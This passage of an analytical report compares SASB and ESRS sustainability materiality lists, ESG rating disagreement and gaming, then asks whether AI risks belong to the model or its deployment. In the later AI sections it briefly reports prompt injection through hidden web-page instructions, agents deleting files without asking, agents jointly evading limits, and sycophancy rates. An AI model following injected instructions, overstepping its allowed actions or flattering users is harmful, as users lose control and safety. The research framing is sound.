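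Controlling for profitability could hide part of the effect that the test is meant to find. If a hospital company reduces surgical errors, pays less compensation and makes more money as a result, those profits are a real benefit of the improvement. Khan and colleagues found better growth in profits, which fits this account. But Ahn and colleagues measured size, profitability and growth before the scores changed, so those profits can't have come from the latest improvement. They could still have come from earlier ones, and *Material ESG Alpha* explicitly leaves open the possibility that material topics affect profits. Neither article had an experiment, or anything close to one, in which some companies improved on a topic for reasons unrelated to their finances.

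The evidence for alpha from SASB's lists looks weak, because the alpha depends on the choice of model and disappears after controlling for two well-established factors. This does not show that SASB chose the wrong topics.

### What materiality requires

A fact can be material without producing alpha. *Material ESG Alpha* defends SASB's lists on this ground, since the Supreme Court's reasonable-shareholder test does not require excess returns. In a market that works well, alpha comes only from information that is both important and overlooked. Suppose a hospital company reports a sharp rise in serious errors and its shares fall 8% that afternoon. The report was plainly material, but anyone who buys the shares the next morning pays a price that already reflects the bad news and can expect only a normal return.

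A good list can therefore fail the alpha test, and a poor one can pass if established companies happen to improve first on the topics it contains. In the original article, the difference between the top and bottom portfolios disappeared when Khan and colleagues waited an extra year before buying, which hints that the advantage fades quickly.

The legal defence has a weakness, though, because the test also depends on the "total mix" of information. If an investor can learn nearly everything in the material score from size, profits and growth, the score adds little to the mix. The best reply is that KLD's ones and zeros are a crude summary. An investor might learn much more from the number of serious errors at a hospital than from a database entry marking a "concern".

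Other tests come closer to the legal idea. In *Material Sustainability Information and Stock Price Informativeness*, Grewal, Hauptmann and Serafeim (2021) found that share prices contained more company-specific information when companies voluntarily disclosed more on SASB's topics, while disclosure on other topics made no difference. SASB released its standards at different times for different industries, and the result held when they compared industries before and after release. Companies that choose to disclose may differ from those that don't, but this is better evidence for the lists than the returns are.

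The remaining evidence is mixed. *Material ESG Alpha* describes work by Serafeim and Yoon, who found that share prices rise on good news about material topics, and a study by Burzillo, Shaffer and Sloan, who found little reaction in prices or trading when companies published reports using SASB's standards. Perhaps the reports contained little that investors didn't already know. In an international study by Khan alone, a portfolio chosen on corporate governance had an alpha of 31 basis points a month, and adding material environmental and social topics raised it to 32.

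### Adoption came first

*Material ESG Alpha* reports that in May 2021 SASB's chief executive told the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission that "independent research from Harvard Business School" had validated the effectiveness of SASB's process. That research was the 2016 article. The word "independent" overstated the case, because Serafeim had served on SASB's Standards Council, which reviewed the lists, as the article discloses. The two other studies that the chief executive cited also left out the profitability and growth factors.

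The number of companies reporting SASB metrics rose from 117 in 2019 to 1,325 by the end of 2021. By March 2022, more than 258 institutional investors, with $76 trillion under management, supported SASB or used its standards. Many of them may have had good reasons other than higher returns, such as wanting competitors to report the same figures. But those who adopted the lists because they expected higher returns were relying on early results, which the article reporting them called "first evidence" in its title.

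Wide adoption also makes a list harder to test. Göttsche and colleagues (2025), in *A double-edged sword*, found that after SASB published its standards, companies improved on the listed topics and got worse on the unlisted ones. Ratings from those years partly reflect the list, so they are poor evidence of whether SASB chose well. If SASB wrongly left a topic off, publishing the list may have led companies to do worse on it.

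Tests based on share prices cannot validate a list meant to show impact materiality. *Material ESG Alpha* points out that alpha measures wealth moving from one investor to another, not whether society is better off. The bank that wrongly refuses a few hundred recent immigrants could have a normal share price. Researchers would have to count the harm directly to find out whether a list covers such cases. *Material ESG Alpha* reports that Bochkay, Choi and Hales did something like this and found fewer workplace injuries and lower toxic releases at companies that had voluntarily adopted SASB's standards. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to check a list against recorded incidents.

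## Comparability and gaming in sustainability reporting

An industry list that doesn't predict share prices can still be useful if it leads competitors to report comparable figures. But readers need different kinds of comparison. An investor choosing between two hospital companies needs to compare companies within an industry. A pension fund deciding whether to hold hospitals or drinks makers needs to compare across industries, and a regulator checking whether a company has improved needs to compare its figures over time.

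### What a list makes comparable

Suppose a hospital group and a soft drinks maker publish these invented figures:

| Measure | Hospital group | Average hospital company | Drinks maker | Average drinks company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries per 100 employees | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Serious medical errors per 10,000 admissions | 4 | 7 | – | – |
| Litres of water used per litre of drink | – | – | 2.0 | 2.5 |

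The figures for medical errors and water use are typical of an industry list. They allow comparisons within each industry, and both companies do better than their average competitor. But nobody can compare four medical errors with two litres of water, so the figures don't help the pension fund decide which company has the more serious problem.

A common core would require every company to report figures such as its injury rate. If a drinks maker reports a lower rate than a hospital group, someone choosing where to work would conclude that the drinks maker is safer. An investor judging the managers might well prefer the hospital group, because hospital work is riskier and the group's rate is lower than its competitors', while the drinks maker's rate is twice its industry's average. Both conclusions are reasonable. A common metric lets readers compare companies across industries, but they often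 need the industry average as well to interpret it.

Industry-specific lists of metrics make companies easier to compare within an industry but harder to compare across industries, unless the lists share metrics. Many of SASB's lists do, but small differences in definition can make the shared metrics less comparable. According to the IFRS Foundation, a few respondents to the ISSB's 2025 consultation complained that similar metrics had inconsistent technical protocols in different industries.

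Comparisons over time need definitions that stay the same. If next year's standard stopped counting injuries that need only first aid, the hospital group's rate might fall from 6 to 4 without any ward becoming safer. This can happen under any standard, but industry lists have more parts to revise, and a company that changes industry may have to start a new series of figures. *ISSB Prepares for Final SASB Updates with New Proposals* (Whitebrook, 2026) reports that the ISSB's latest proposals tighten the language and clarify the definitions in three industries. That should make future figures easier to compare with each other but somewhat harder to compare with past ones. The ISSB also proposed that its first set of amendments take effect after 12 to 18 months, with earlier use allowed, so competitors could use different versions for a while.

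The European Union has the same problem with its common core. For financial years that begin in 2026, a company can use the 2023 standards as amended in 2025, the revised standards, or a hybrid of the two, according to *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arendt. Three competitors could choose three different versions. Arendt adds that no mapping from the old datapoints to the new ones has appeared, so readers have to work out which figures match. There is little evidence yet on how comparable the first ESRS reports were, and any findings will concern a version that companies will soon stop using.

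### Why raters disagree about the same company

Much of the evidence on comparability comes from rating agencies, which turn company reports and other data into scores for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. If the information were easy to compare, agencies should give the same company similar scores. But *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports an average correlation of only 0.54 between six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, compared with 0.99 between credit ratings.

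Berg and colleagues wanted to know where the disagreement came from. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety, and treated each agency's rating as a weighted sum:

rating = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + w₆₄C₆₄

Each C is the company's score in one category, and each w is the weight that the agency gives it. The agencies don't all publish their weights in this form, so Berg and colleagues estimated them from the ratings. The sums reproduced the ratings well, which made it possible to divide the difference between any two agencies into three parts:

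- Scope is the part due to categories that only one of the two agencies covers.
- Measurement is the part that remains in the shared categories when both agencies get the same weights.
- Weight is whatever is left.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement on average, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. When Berg and colleagues used SASB's categories instead of their own, measurement's share rose to 60%. Another statistical method made scope about as important as measurement, so the exact split is uncertain, but weight mattered little with both methods.

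Measurement differences arise because there are many ways to score the same thing. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases over working conditions. Agencies disagreed even about simple facts. Sustainalytics' and Refinitiv's scores for whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people had a correlation of 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores were negatively correlated, so companies that scored well with one agency tended to score badly with the other.

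These results suggest that agreeing on a list of topics would solve less than half of the problem, because a list mainly settles scope. To settle measurement, a standard also needs exact metrics, and companies have to use them. A presentation published by AFAANZ, the association of accounting academics in Australia and New Zealand, gives an example of what happens when companies don't report the same metrics. One company discloses its staff turnover but not its hours of training, and another does the reverse. Both have reported on their workforce, but a reader can't compare them on either measure.

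Better company reports would not remove all the disagreement between raters. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's general view of a company seemed to influence its scores in unrelated categories, and that this effect explained about 15% of the variation in those scores. Some agencies refuse to give a company a good score on any question it leaves blank in their questionnaire, whatever its performance.

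### Does more disclosure help?

More disclosure reduces disagreement among credit analysts and among analysts who forecast profits. In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) expected it to increase disagreement among ESG rating agencies. If a company discloses nothing about injuries, agencies tend to use similar rules of thumb, such as assuming the industry average. Once it publishes an injury rate, each agency has to decide whether the rate is good, and they may reach different conclusions.

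A study of 5,637 companies from 2004 to 2016 found that ESG rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Disagreement about a given company also tended to rise when its disclosure increased. The study used ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics, and a Bloomberg score for how much each company disclosed. It also found that disagreement grew more for companies in countries or on stock exchanges that had introduced compulsory ESG disclosure than for companies elsewhere. This is stronger evidence that disclosure caused the disagreement, although a new law may also change how agencies treat a country's companies.

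The effect came mainly from environmental and social ratings. Christensen and colleagues point out that governance has had widely accepted codes for years, so agencies have a clearer idea of what a good result looks like. On this account, disclosure rules work well once people agree on how to judge the information.

Other researchers found less disagreement about American companies that voluntarily published ESG reports than about those that didn't. They couldn't reproduce the international study's positive link between disagreement and Bloomberg's score in their sample. They measured disclosure by whether a company issued a report and what was in it, whereas Bloomberg's score also draws on other sources. About 70% of the observations in the international study came from outside the United States, many from places with compulsory disclosure. So voluntary reports and legal mandates may have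 different effects, and neither result shows what effect an industry list would have.

A comparison between countries is even less conclusive. Bence Lukács and Péter Molnár studied ratings of leading companies in the United States, China, Japan, Germany and India. According to Mirova's *Companies' ESG performance under soft and hard regulation environment*, their measure of divergence ranged from 48 in Japan to 82 in China, with the United States at 72. Five countries are too few to separate the effect of disclosure rules from the other differences between them.

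### What changed after SASB published its lists

SASB published its provisional lists one sector at a time, on a timetable it had set in 2012 before publishing any of them. This allowed *Disclosure standards and communication norms* (Bochkay, Hales and Serafeim, 2021) to compare companies whose list had come out with companies whose list had not. The paper studies earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results and take questions from analysts. Research assistants read the descriptions of 444 disclosure topics and built a dictionary of terms for each industry, so that emissions would count for an airline and data privacy for an online shop, but not the other way round.

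After a list came out, companies' discussion of its topics rose by 21.3% of the median amount. The increase was 57.6% among companies that had previously said little about these topics and 7.9% among the others. Companies also responded more strongly in industries where managers had disagreed about which topics were relevant. This suggests that the lists helped competitors converge on the same topics, which is the main requirement for comparability within an industry.

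Companies did not talk more about ESG topics overall, and they talked less about topics that were not on their industry's list. So the lists seem to have changed which topics companies discussed more than how much they discussed ESG. This probably made it easier for investors to compare two airlines, but it may have made it harder to compare an airline with an online shop, because each now had less reason to discuss the other's topics.

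The published version covered 2,915 companies over 13 years and had similar results, according to *Standards Boost Sustainability Talk*, a summary from Hales's business school, Texas McCombs. Hales, who chaired SASB's board at the time of the 2021 paper, and Serafeim had both helped develop the standards. Their design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it measures what is said on calls, and two airlines can both spend ten minutes on emissions without giving comparable figures.

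Written reports changed in the same direction. Researchers writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, found that the ratio of material to immaterial information rose by 11% after SASB's guidance came out. Again, this finding concerns the choice of topics and provides little information about measurement.

There is little direct evidence that industry-specific guidelines make ESG information more consistent. The closest study examined large European and American companies and found that adopting a reporting standard made no difference to how much rating agencies disagreed. It covered sustainability standards in general, so it may have missed an effect of industry-specific ones.

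Voluntary adoption also leaves gaps. *When companies choose their reporting standards* (Bochkay, Choi and Hales, 2022) found that companies were more likely to adopt SASB's standards if they were larger, if they already published sustainability information, or if their peers used the standards. An investor may therefore be able to compare most of the large companies in an industry but few of the small ones. Adopters had better safety and pollution records, which could be because the standards helped or because companies with good figures were more willing to publish them.

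### Choosing a favourable industry

Once ratings or rules depend on a company's reports, the company has a reason to improve the reports without improving its conduct. Under an industry-specific standard, it can do this by choosing which industry it reports under. For example, a drinks maker with 4 injuries per 100 employees would look bad beside other drinks companies if they averaged 2, but good in a broader food and drinks industry that included slaughterhouses and averaged 5. The company could also choose an industry whose list of reporting topics omits the one on which it does worst.

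Rating agencies disagree about which industry a company belongs to. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the example of British American Tobacco, which Refinitiv put in food and beverages and MSCI put in tobacco. Agencies that agreed on the industry could still compare a company with different competitors. In 2014, S&P's tobacco industry had nine companies, while MSCI's had 36.

To estimate the effect, Kim and colleagues simulated how Refinitiv and S&P would each score companies for which both had raw data on the same metrics. Where the agencies' raw data were nearly the same, differences in industries and peer groups accounted for about 30% of the divergence between industry-level scores. The effect on individual companies was smaller. Differences in how agencies scored whole industries explained 4.68% of the variation in companies' overall ratings and 10.04% in their environmental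 ratings.

In this research the agencies classified the companies, and nothing suggests that British American Tobacco asked to be in food and beverages. The results show that a company could gain from a favourable classification, but not how often companies seek one. Documented cases of companies seeking favourable classifications under SASB's standards are hard to find.

An obvious remedy is to have someone else assign a company's industry, as SASB's lookup tool does for listed companies, but the company still has to decide which standards apply to its business, and the boundaries can be vague. For example, the metals and mining standard covers companies that dig up ore, smelt it, make metal products or provide services to mines, and some respondents to the ISSB's consultation objected that a company with only a smelter does no mining. National standard-setters asked for clearer industry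 descriptions and a mapping to other classification systems, such as the EU's. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend harmonizing the classifications that rating agencies use. How much these measures would reduce gaming is unknown.

A uniform standard largely avoids the problem because every company has to answer the same questions, whatever its industry. But readers may still want to compare a company with similar ones, and then the choice of peer group matters again.

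### Declaring an awkward topic immaterial

A company can also accept its industry classification but decide that an embarrassing topic is not material to it. Many such decisions will be honest, since the industry topic lists describe typical companies and allow departures. An outsider has trouble telling honest decisions from self-serving ones because the company holds most of the evidence.

The best-documented example is *Matrixx*, a securities case in which the drug maker unsuccessfully defended its silence about side effects. Nobody seems to have counted how often companies do something similar in sustainability reports, and a count would be difficult because researchers would need to know what each company left out.

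The revised ESRS may make the problem harder to detect. A company that drops a topic can now cite the ban on immaterial information, and the top-down method lets it dismiss a whole topic at once. It must check every year for significant changes, but if it finds none, it doesn't have to repeat the assessment. Arendt notes that the standards contain no numerical materiality thresholds or sector-specific templates.

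One remedy is to require companies to explain omissions, as GRI does. Some respondents had asked for a general duty to comply or explain, but the EU adopted only a narrower rule for topics that companies may temporarily leave out. A company that leaves out such a topic must still disclose whether it judged the topic material and, if so, describe its policies, targets, actions and metrics.

Readers can compare a company's explanation with its competitors', but it is unclear whether the duty to explain changes what companies disclose. A company might write one sentence saying it has no significant exposure and repeat it every year. An outside check of the materiality assessment could help, though it may also add to over-disclosure.

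Even a uniform standard lets companies declare awkward topics immaterial if, like the ESRS, it leaves materiality to each company's judgement. Compulsory metrics would prevent this, because a company that has to publish its injury rate can't avoid doing so by calling injuries immaterial. But many companies would then publish figures that are of no use to anyone.

### Writing boilerplate

Boilerplate is general language that would be true of almost any company, such as a statement that patient safety is a priority. It lets a company cover a topic without telling readers anything useful. SASB reported that about half of the companies registered with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission gave fairly generic sustainability information in their filings.

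Some researchers have tried to measure boilerplate by the share of a report's text made up of eight-word phrases repeated from the previous year's report. In the study of American companies, rating agencies disagreed more about companies whose reports had more repetition or a more positive tone, and less about companies with longer reports. Repeated wording is an imperfect sign of boilerplate, since a company whose policy has not changed might reasonably describe it in the same words.

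Compulsory metrics are a natural remedy, because they require a company to report figures such as its error rate instead of describing its values. But it matters what the metrics measure. ESG reporting has mostly measured activities rather than outcomes, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG*. For example, a hospital can accurately report that all its nurses took a safety course even if the number of errors stays the same.

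Outcome metrics are harder to game in this way, but raters find them harder to agree on. The published version of *Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?* found more disagreement about outcomes than about policies. Anyone can check whether a hospital has a safety policy, but to judge the hospital's error rate, a rater has to consider how sick the patients were and how carefully staff recorded mistakes.

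When a standard fixes its metrics, companies know what to optimize for. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed standardizing ESG ratings because that would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. They were writing about ratings, not company disclosures, but the worry applies to any metric that companies know in advance. If a hospital is judged by its number of serious errors, its staff might start recording borderline cases as minor ones.

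The evidence for assurance, in which an outside firm checks the report, is somewhat stronger than for the other remedies. In the comparison of large European and American companies, assurance was associated with less disagreement among raters, while adopting a reporting standard was not. The study of American companies also found that ESG reports were more strongly linked to lower disagreement when an outside firm, especially an accounting firm, had assured them. Neither result proves that assurance removes boilerplate. An assurer can confirm that a statement is accurate even when it is too vague to be useful, and careful companies may be more willing to pay for assurance. In 2019, only about a quarter of the large American companies that published ESG reports sought assurance.

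A uniform standard would suffer from boilerplate at least as much, because general questions invite general answers.

### Influencing the list while it is being drafted

The last way to game a list of topics is to keep an awkward one off it. Companies had several chances to influence SASB's lists. According to Bochkay and colleagues, SASB's staff first researched an industry and proposed topics, then asked a working group of experts from companies, investors and other groups whether to add or remove any. The staff revised the proposal and published it for comment before issuing the provisional standard.

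SASB needed help from people inside each industry, because they know which figures exist and which are misleading. But according to Proxy Preview's *SASB Addresses Growing Demand For Sustainability Disclosure*, each standard needed overwhelming consensus to be published. That requirement protects companies from poorly supported topics, but it may also have given them something close to a veto over any topic they all opposed, even one that investors liked.

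The article in ProMarket found that companies in the working groups gradually increased their material disclosures while SASB was writing the standards. They may have learned what investors wanted, or they may have steered the lists towards topics they were already preparing to report. The amount of disclosure alone can't show which. A better test would compare the topics staff first proposed with the final lists, and check whether the companies in the working groups did badly on the deleted topics.

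The revision of the ESRS is a clearer case of companies getting what they asked for. Arendt reports that the final text directly addressed company concerns by confirming that companies need not redo the full materiality assessment every year, and by letting them use regional or sector averages instead of collecting information from suppliers. These changes reduce costs, but an average can hide a supplier with unusually bad conditions. Companies did not always ask for less, and the EU kept the disclosures on corruption and late payment in full, partly in response to positions they took in the consultation.

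Standard-setters have mostly relied on open procedures to limit this kind of influence. They publish drafts and summaries of comments, and they consult investors as well as companies. These steps make influence easier to see, but there is little evidence on whether they reduce it. Investors often participate less than companies, as in the UK committee's review.

A uniform standard also goes through drafting, and each requirement affects far more companies, so more of them have a reason to oppose it. But investors and campaigners can concentrate on one draft, whereas few have time to follow 77 industry lists. A narrow industry list may attract comments mainly from the companies that will have to use it.

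## Which AI risks belong to the model and which to the deployment

Whether AI standards should differ by sector, as SASB's do, depends on how much a risk changes when a model moves from a hospital to a bank. If the risk hardly changes, the provider can test for it once and everyone can use the result. If it changes a lot, a hospital will learn little from a test of the model alone.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

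In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying how and where people will use the model. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, deals mainly with misuse.

Their first premise is that harm often depends on facts outside the text a model produces. A phishing email may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. A real colleague could send the same words, and only the attachment makes the email malicious.

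They add that the model doesn't have those facts, because an attacker can ask for the email without mentioning the attachment. The model then can't distinguish the attacker's request from a manager's. It could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. So defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

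Attackers can trick a model into ignoring its safety training, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor consider potentially fixable. But an attacker who wants a persuasive email doesn't need such a trick. Training a model never to write anything false wouldn't be enough to prevent misuse either, because a propagandist could have it summarise real news stories accurately and then add the misleading context by hand.

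The essay allows some exceptions, including memorised copyrighted text. Another is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which a model should refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. The essay originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model has no way to verify consent. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction, but still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, since users would lose much less than if developers blocked all emails.

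A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones can still refuse both, which may be sensible if few people would miss the answers to the harmless ones. The case against building safety measures into the model therefore depends on how much legitimate use they would block, which varies from one risk to another.

### O'Keefe's reply

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agreed with many of the points in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but objected to the blanket statement in its title. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that deciding where each belongs takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves said that training models to refuse harmful requests was not useless, so the two sides differ mostly over how many exceptions there are.

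*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) supports O'Keefe's position. It describes how developers can limit what a model can do through the training data, through changes to the model itself, or through filters on its inputs, outputs and actions. Each method has its own weaknesses when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them.

Some readers of "AI as Normal Technology" objected in the comments that the essay considers people who misuse a model but leaves out a model that does something malicious without being asked. Another reader thought the essay confused the plausible claim that a safe model isn't enough for safety with the implausible claim that a model can't be unsafe. A law teacher added that people can misuse planes and medicines too, yet regulators still check that both are safe in ordinary use.

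O'Keefe's reply is about where to put safety measures, whereas an evaluation standard has to specify where to test. These can be different places. The hospital's dose filter is outside the model, but to decide whether it needs the filter, the hospital has to know how often the model makes up doses.

### Four hard cases

**Help with a biological weapon.** Narayanan and Kapoor counted this risk as evidence for their view. They argued that information about pathogens is already on the internet, that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result, and that questions about those steps look like ordinary biology. To be sure of not helping a terrorist, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. But a developer can reduce the risk without eliminating it, for instance by blocking a narrow set of questions that few researchers ask. Models have also become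 much more capable since 2024, so claims that they add little help need rechecking.

Intent matters for deciding what a model should refuse, but evaluators can measure how much help the model can give without knowing anyone's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted testers to do similar work to warn early of what attackers could achieve with the newest models. The result matters to a government however carefully a hospital has set up its own product, because an attacker will look for the deployment with the weakest safeguards.

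The deployment matters much more when the risk is a wrong drug dose. Suppose a model puts a wrong dose in 2% of discharge notes. At one hospital, a filter catches half of these errors and doctors catch four-fifths of the rest, so 0.2% of patients go home with a wrong dose. Another hospital uses the same model but has no filter, and its hurried doctors catch only half of the errors, so 1% of patients go home with a wrong dose, five times the rate at the first hospital. The provider's 2% figure is still useful to both hospitals, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who excluded flawed medical advice from their argument, agreed that it makes sense to study models for this kind of harm.

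The deployment can also change what the model writes. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe two clinical products built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model wouldn't show which product a patient would get.

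A model may have learned from its training data to associate certain names or postcodes with unpaid debts. The provider can test for this with pairs of loan applications that differ only in the name. But the effect on applicants depends on whether a bank's software shows the model their names and whether loan officers follow its advice.

Risk also depends on the people affected. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared safety scores for AI advice with and without information about the user. Claude Sonnet 4's financial advice scored 4.62 without it. When the scoring accounted for the user's circumstances, the advice scored 5.36 for people with low vulnerability and 2.86 for people with high vulnerability. The study looked at consumers asking for advice, not loan officers, but an average score could similarly mislead a bank with many customers in financial trouble.

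Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a coding tool, it might waste a programmer's afternoon. It could be dangerous for a distressed user who has decided to stop taking their medication and wants to hear that this is brave.

Sycophancy is widespread among leading models, but a provider's single measurement of it may not hold for every deployment. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models and found that only 33.8% of their answers to a set of sycophancy questions were not sycophantic, with individual models ranging from 11% to 49%. Inside software that splits a task into parts, Claude Opus 4.6 became more sycophantic by 16.8 percentage points, and Llama 4 became less so by 18.8 points. A test of either model alone would have given the wrong figure for that product.

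### Three classes of risk

These cases suggest sorting risks by how much they change with the deployment.

| Class | What changes with the deployment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Little | Help with a biological weapon; child sexual abuse material |
| Deployment-dependent | How often the harm occurs, or how bad it is | Wrong doses; biased loan advice; deleted files |
| Collective | The risk appears only when many deployments are considered together | Errors that spread between AI agents; the same applicant refused by every bank |

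A risk can be shared across deployments because the output is harmful in itself, because an attacker can choose the deployment, or because the model may behave maliciously wherever it runs. Most of the systemic risks listed in the EU's rules for the most powerful models are shared in this way. The deployment still affects these risks somewhat, since a model that can run programs is more useful to a hacker than one that only writes text.

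Part of a deployment-dependent risk usually comes from the model, such as the 2% of notes with a wrong dose. The provider can measure that part, but only the deployer can see how much of it reaches patients or customers.

Collective risks, which arise when AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) interact, are the hardest to test for because tests of a single agent cannot predict them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists several, such as one agent's mistake spreading through the others, or agents jointly getting around limits that apply to each of them.

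Deployments can create a collective risk without interacting. If one bank's model wrongly refuses recent immigrants, they can apply elsewhere, but if every bank in the area uses the same model, they may be refused everywhere, even though each bank's own error rate looks as modest as before. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a more diffuse risk, for which no single product is responsible. Because any photograph could now be AI-generated, a realistic picture no longer proves much, and everyone has to adapt.

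### Risks that are hard to sort

Some risks depend on both the model and the deployment. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. Li and colleagues cite a test in which such attacks succeeded against GPT-4 24% to 47% of the time. That susceptibility comes with the model, but it does no harm in a product that reads only a hospital's own records and can't send anything out.

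Another case involves agents that work on long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the surrounding software periodically summarises the work so far. If a summary leaves out an instruction to ask before deleting files, the agent may delete them without asking. Li and colleagues report that this has happened in real use. Testers are unlikely to find this problem by asking the model short questions, and many deployers won't know how their supplier's software writes its summaries.

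Models that keep learning from their users would make it even harder to separate model risks from deployment risks. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose users often object, usually for good reasons, when it refuses a request. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less, until the original safety test no longer describes its behavior. If a hospital and a bank each used a copy of such a model, the copies would come to behave differently, and a risk they once shared would come to depend on the deployment. As of January 2026, leading models did not learn this way on a large scale.

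Ordinary updates already cause a milder version of the problem. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proved that tests of a model's visible responses cannot guarantee it will stay safe after an update. A software firm that adapts a model for hospitals therefore can't assume that the provider's test results still hold, even for a shared risk.

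### What model tests leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues checked whether benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare models, measure what matters in a deployment. They chose eight qualities, including whether a model asks for missing details and whether it keeps track of a long conversation. Two outside coders scored 16 benchmarks on each quality. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one even partly covered whether the user can steer how the model reaches its answer.

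The choice of qualities influenced this result. They came mostly from research on how people work with computers, and a test of weapons knowledge has no need to measure whether the user can check the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that another list would have produced a different audit. But Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, found a similar imbalance in 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 articles. Some 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, while 25% assessed how users interact with the output. (Some measures counted in more than one group.)

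To see whether the gap matters, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out details needed for a good answer. Two coders who didn't know which instructions a model had received scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. The table shows the average scores on the incomplete questions.

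| Instructions to the model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence and assumptions, and suggest checks | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Llama did best with no special instructions, although its differences were not statistically significant. So a hospital can't assume that instructions that worked with one model will work with its replacement, and testing either model without the instructions won't show whether they will.

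Each figure in the table is an average of only 12 answers, and GPT-4o was an old model by 2026. The scores also don't show whether the answers were correct or whether real users would have checked them.

Gringras's study is much larger, with 60,112 scored answers, and gives less support to the view that everything depends on the deployment. It tested the six models directly and inside three scaffolds, which are the software and instructions that developers put around a model. On average, two of the scaffolds changed safety scores by less than 2 percentage points, and the third, which splits tasks into parts, lowered them by 7.3 points. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

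Part of the 7.3-point drop may have occurred because the benchmarks were largely multiple-choice and the scaffold often dropped the answer options when it split up a question. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without options and found that the change in format alone could move scores by about 5 to 20 points.

Averages across models can mislead someone buying only one, because sycophancy shifted in opposite directions in different models. Gringras concluded that each configuration needs its own test. One limitation is that he built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study. He called for an independent team to repeat the work with another model. The study covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusals, so it provides little direct evidence about help with weapons.

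### Is the tested model the one in use?

A provider can test a shared risk once for everyone only if everyone then gets the model it tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, another ICML 2026 paper, examined the public documents of seven developers and six companies that host models for others. To connect a safety test to the model they are using, users would need documents that identify the version tested, identify the version in use, and explain which changes lead to a new test. None of the 13 companies' documents did all three.

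The paper also reports four small experiments on models in use. DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on the service people used to reach it. In other experiments, behaviour varied with the language of the question within a single deployment, and over 30 days of repeated questions. Outsiders could not tell whether the model itself or something around it, such as a filter, had changed.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found similar results for nine providers and seven hosts in *Silent Updates*. Seven of the nine providers published safety figures, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model in use was the one behind the figures. For example, customers choose between dated versions of GPT-5, but OpenAI's safety report uses general product names and doesn't specify which versions OpenAI tested. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through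 ten releases. The same version can also come with different safeguards, since Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not.

The two audits don't show that providers secretly swap in less safe models. Both relied on public information, and one person did the scoring for *Silent Updates*, though a co-author checked the evidence. The gap looks fixable. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so customers can confirm that a model is identical to the one tested. Without such labels, customers have to monitor behaviour themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing monitoring methods are too expensive to run regularly on many services, so most updates go unmonitored.

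### When one score is enough

Even with perfect labelling, a single score may favour the wrong model for some users. Consider two invented models with these failure rates:

| Model | Medical tasks | Coding tasks | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| B | 3% | 1% | 2% |

Model B has the better average, but the hospital should prefer A because, in 10,000 discharge notes, A would make about 100 errors and B about 300. The software company should go by the average and buy B.

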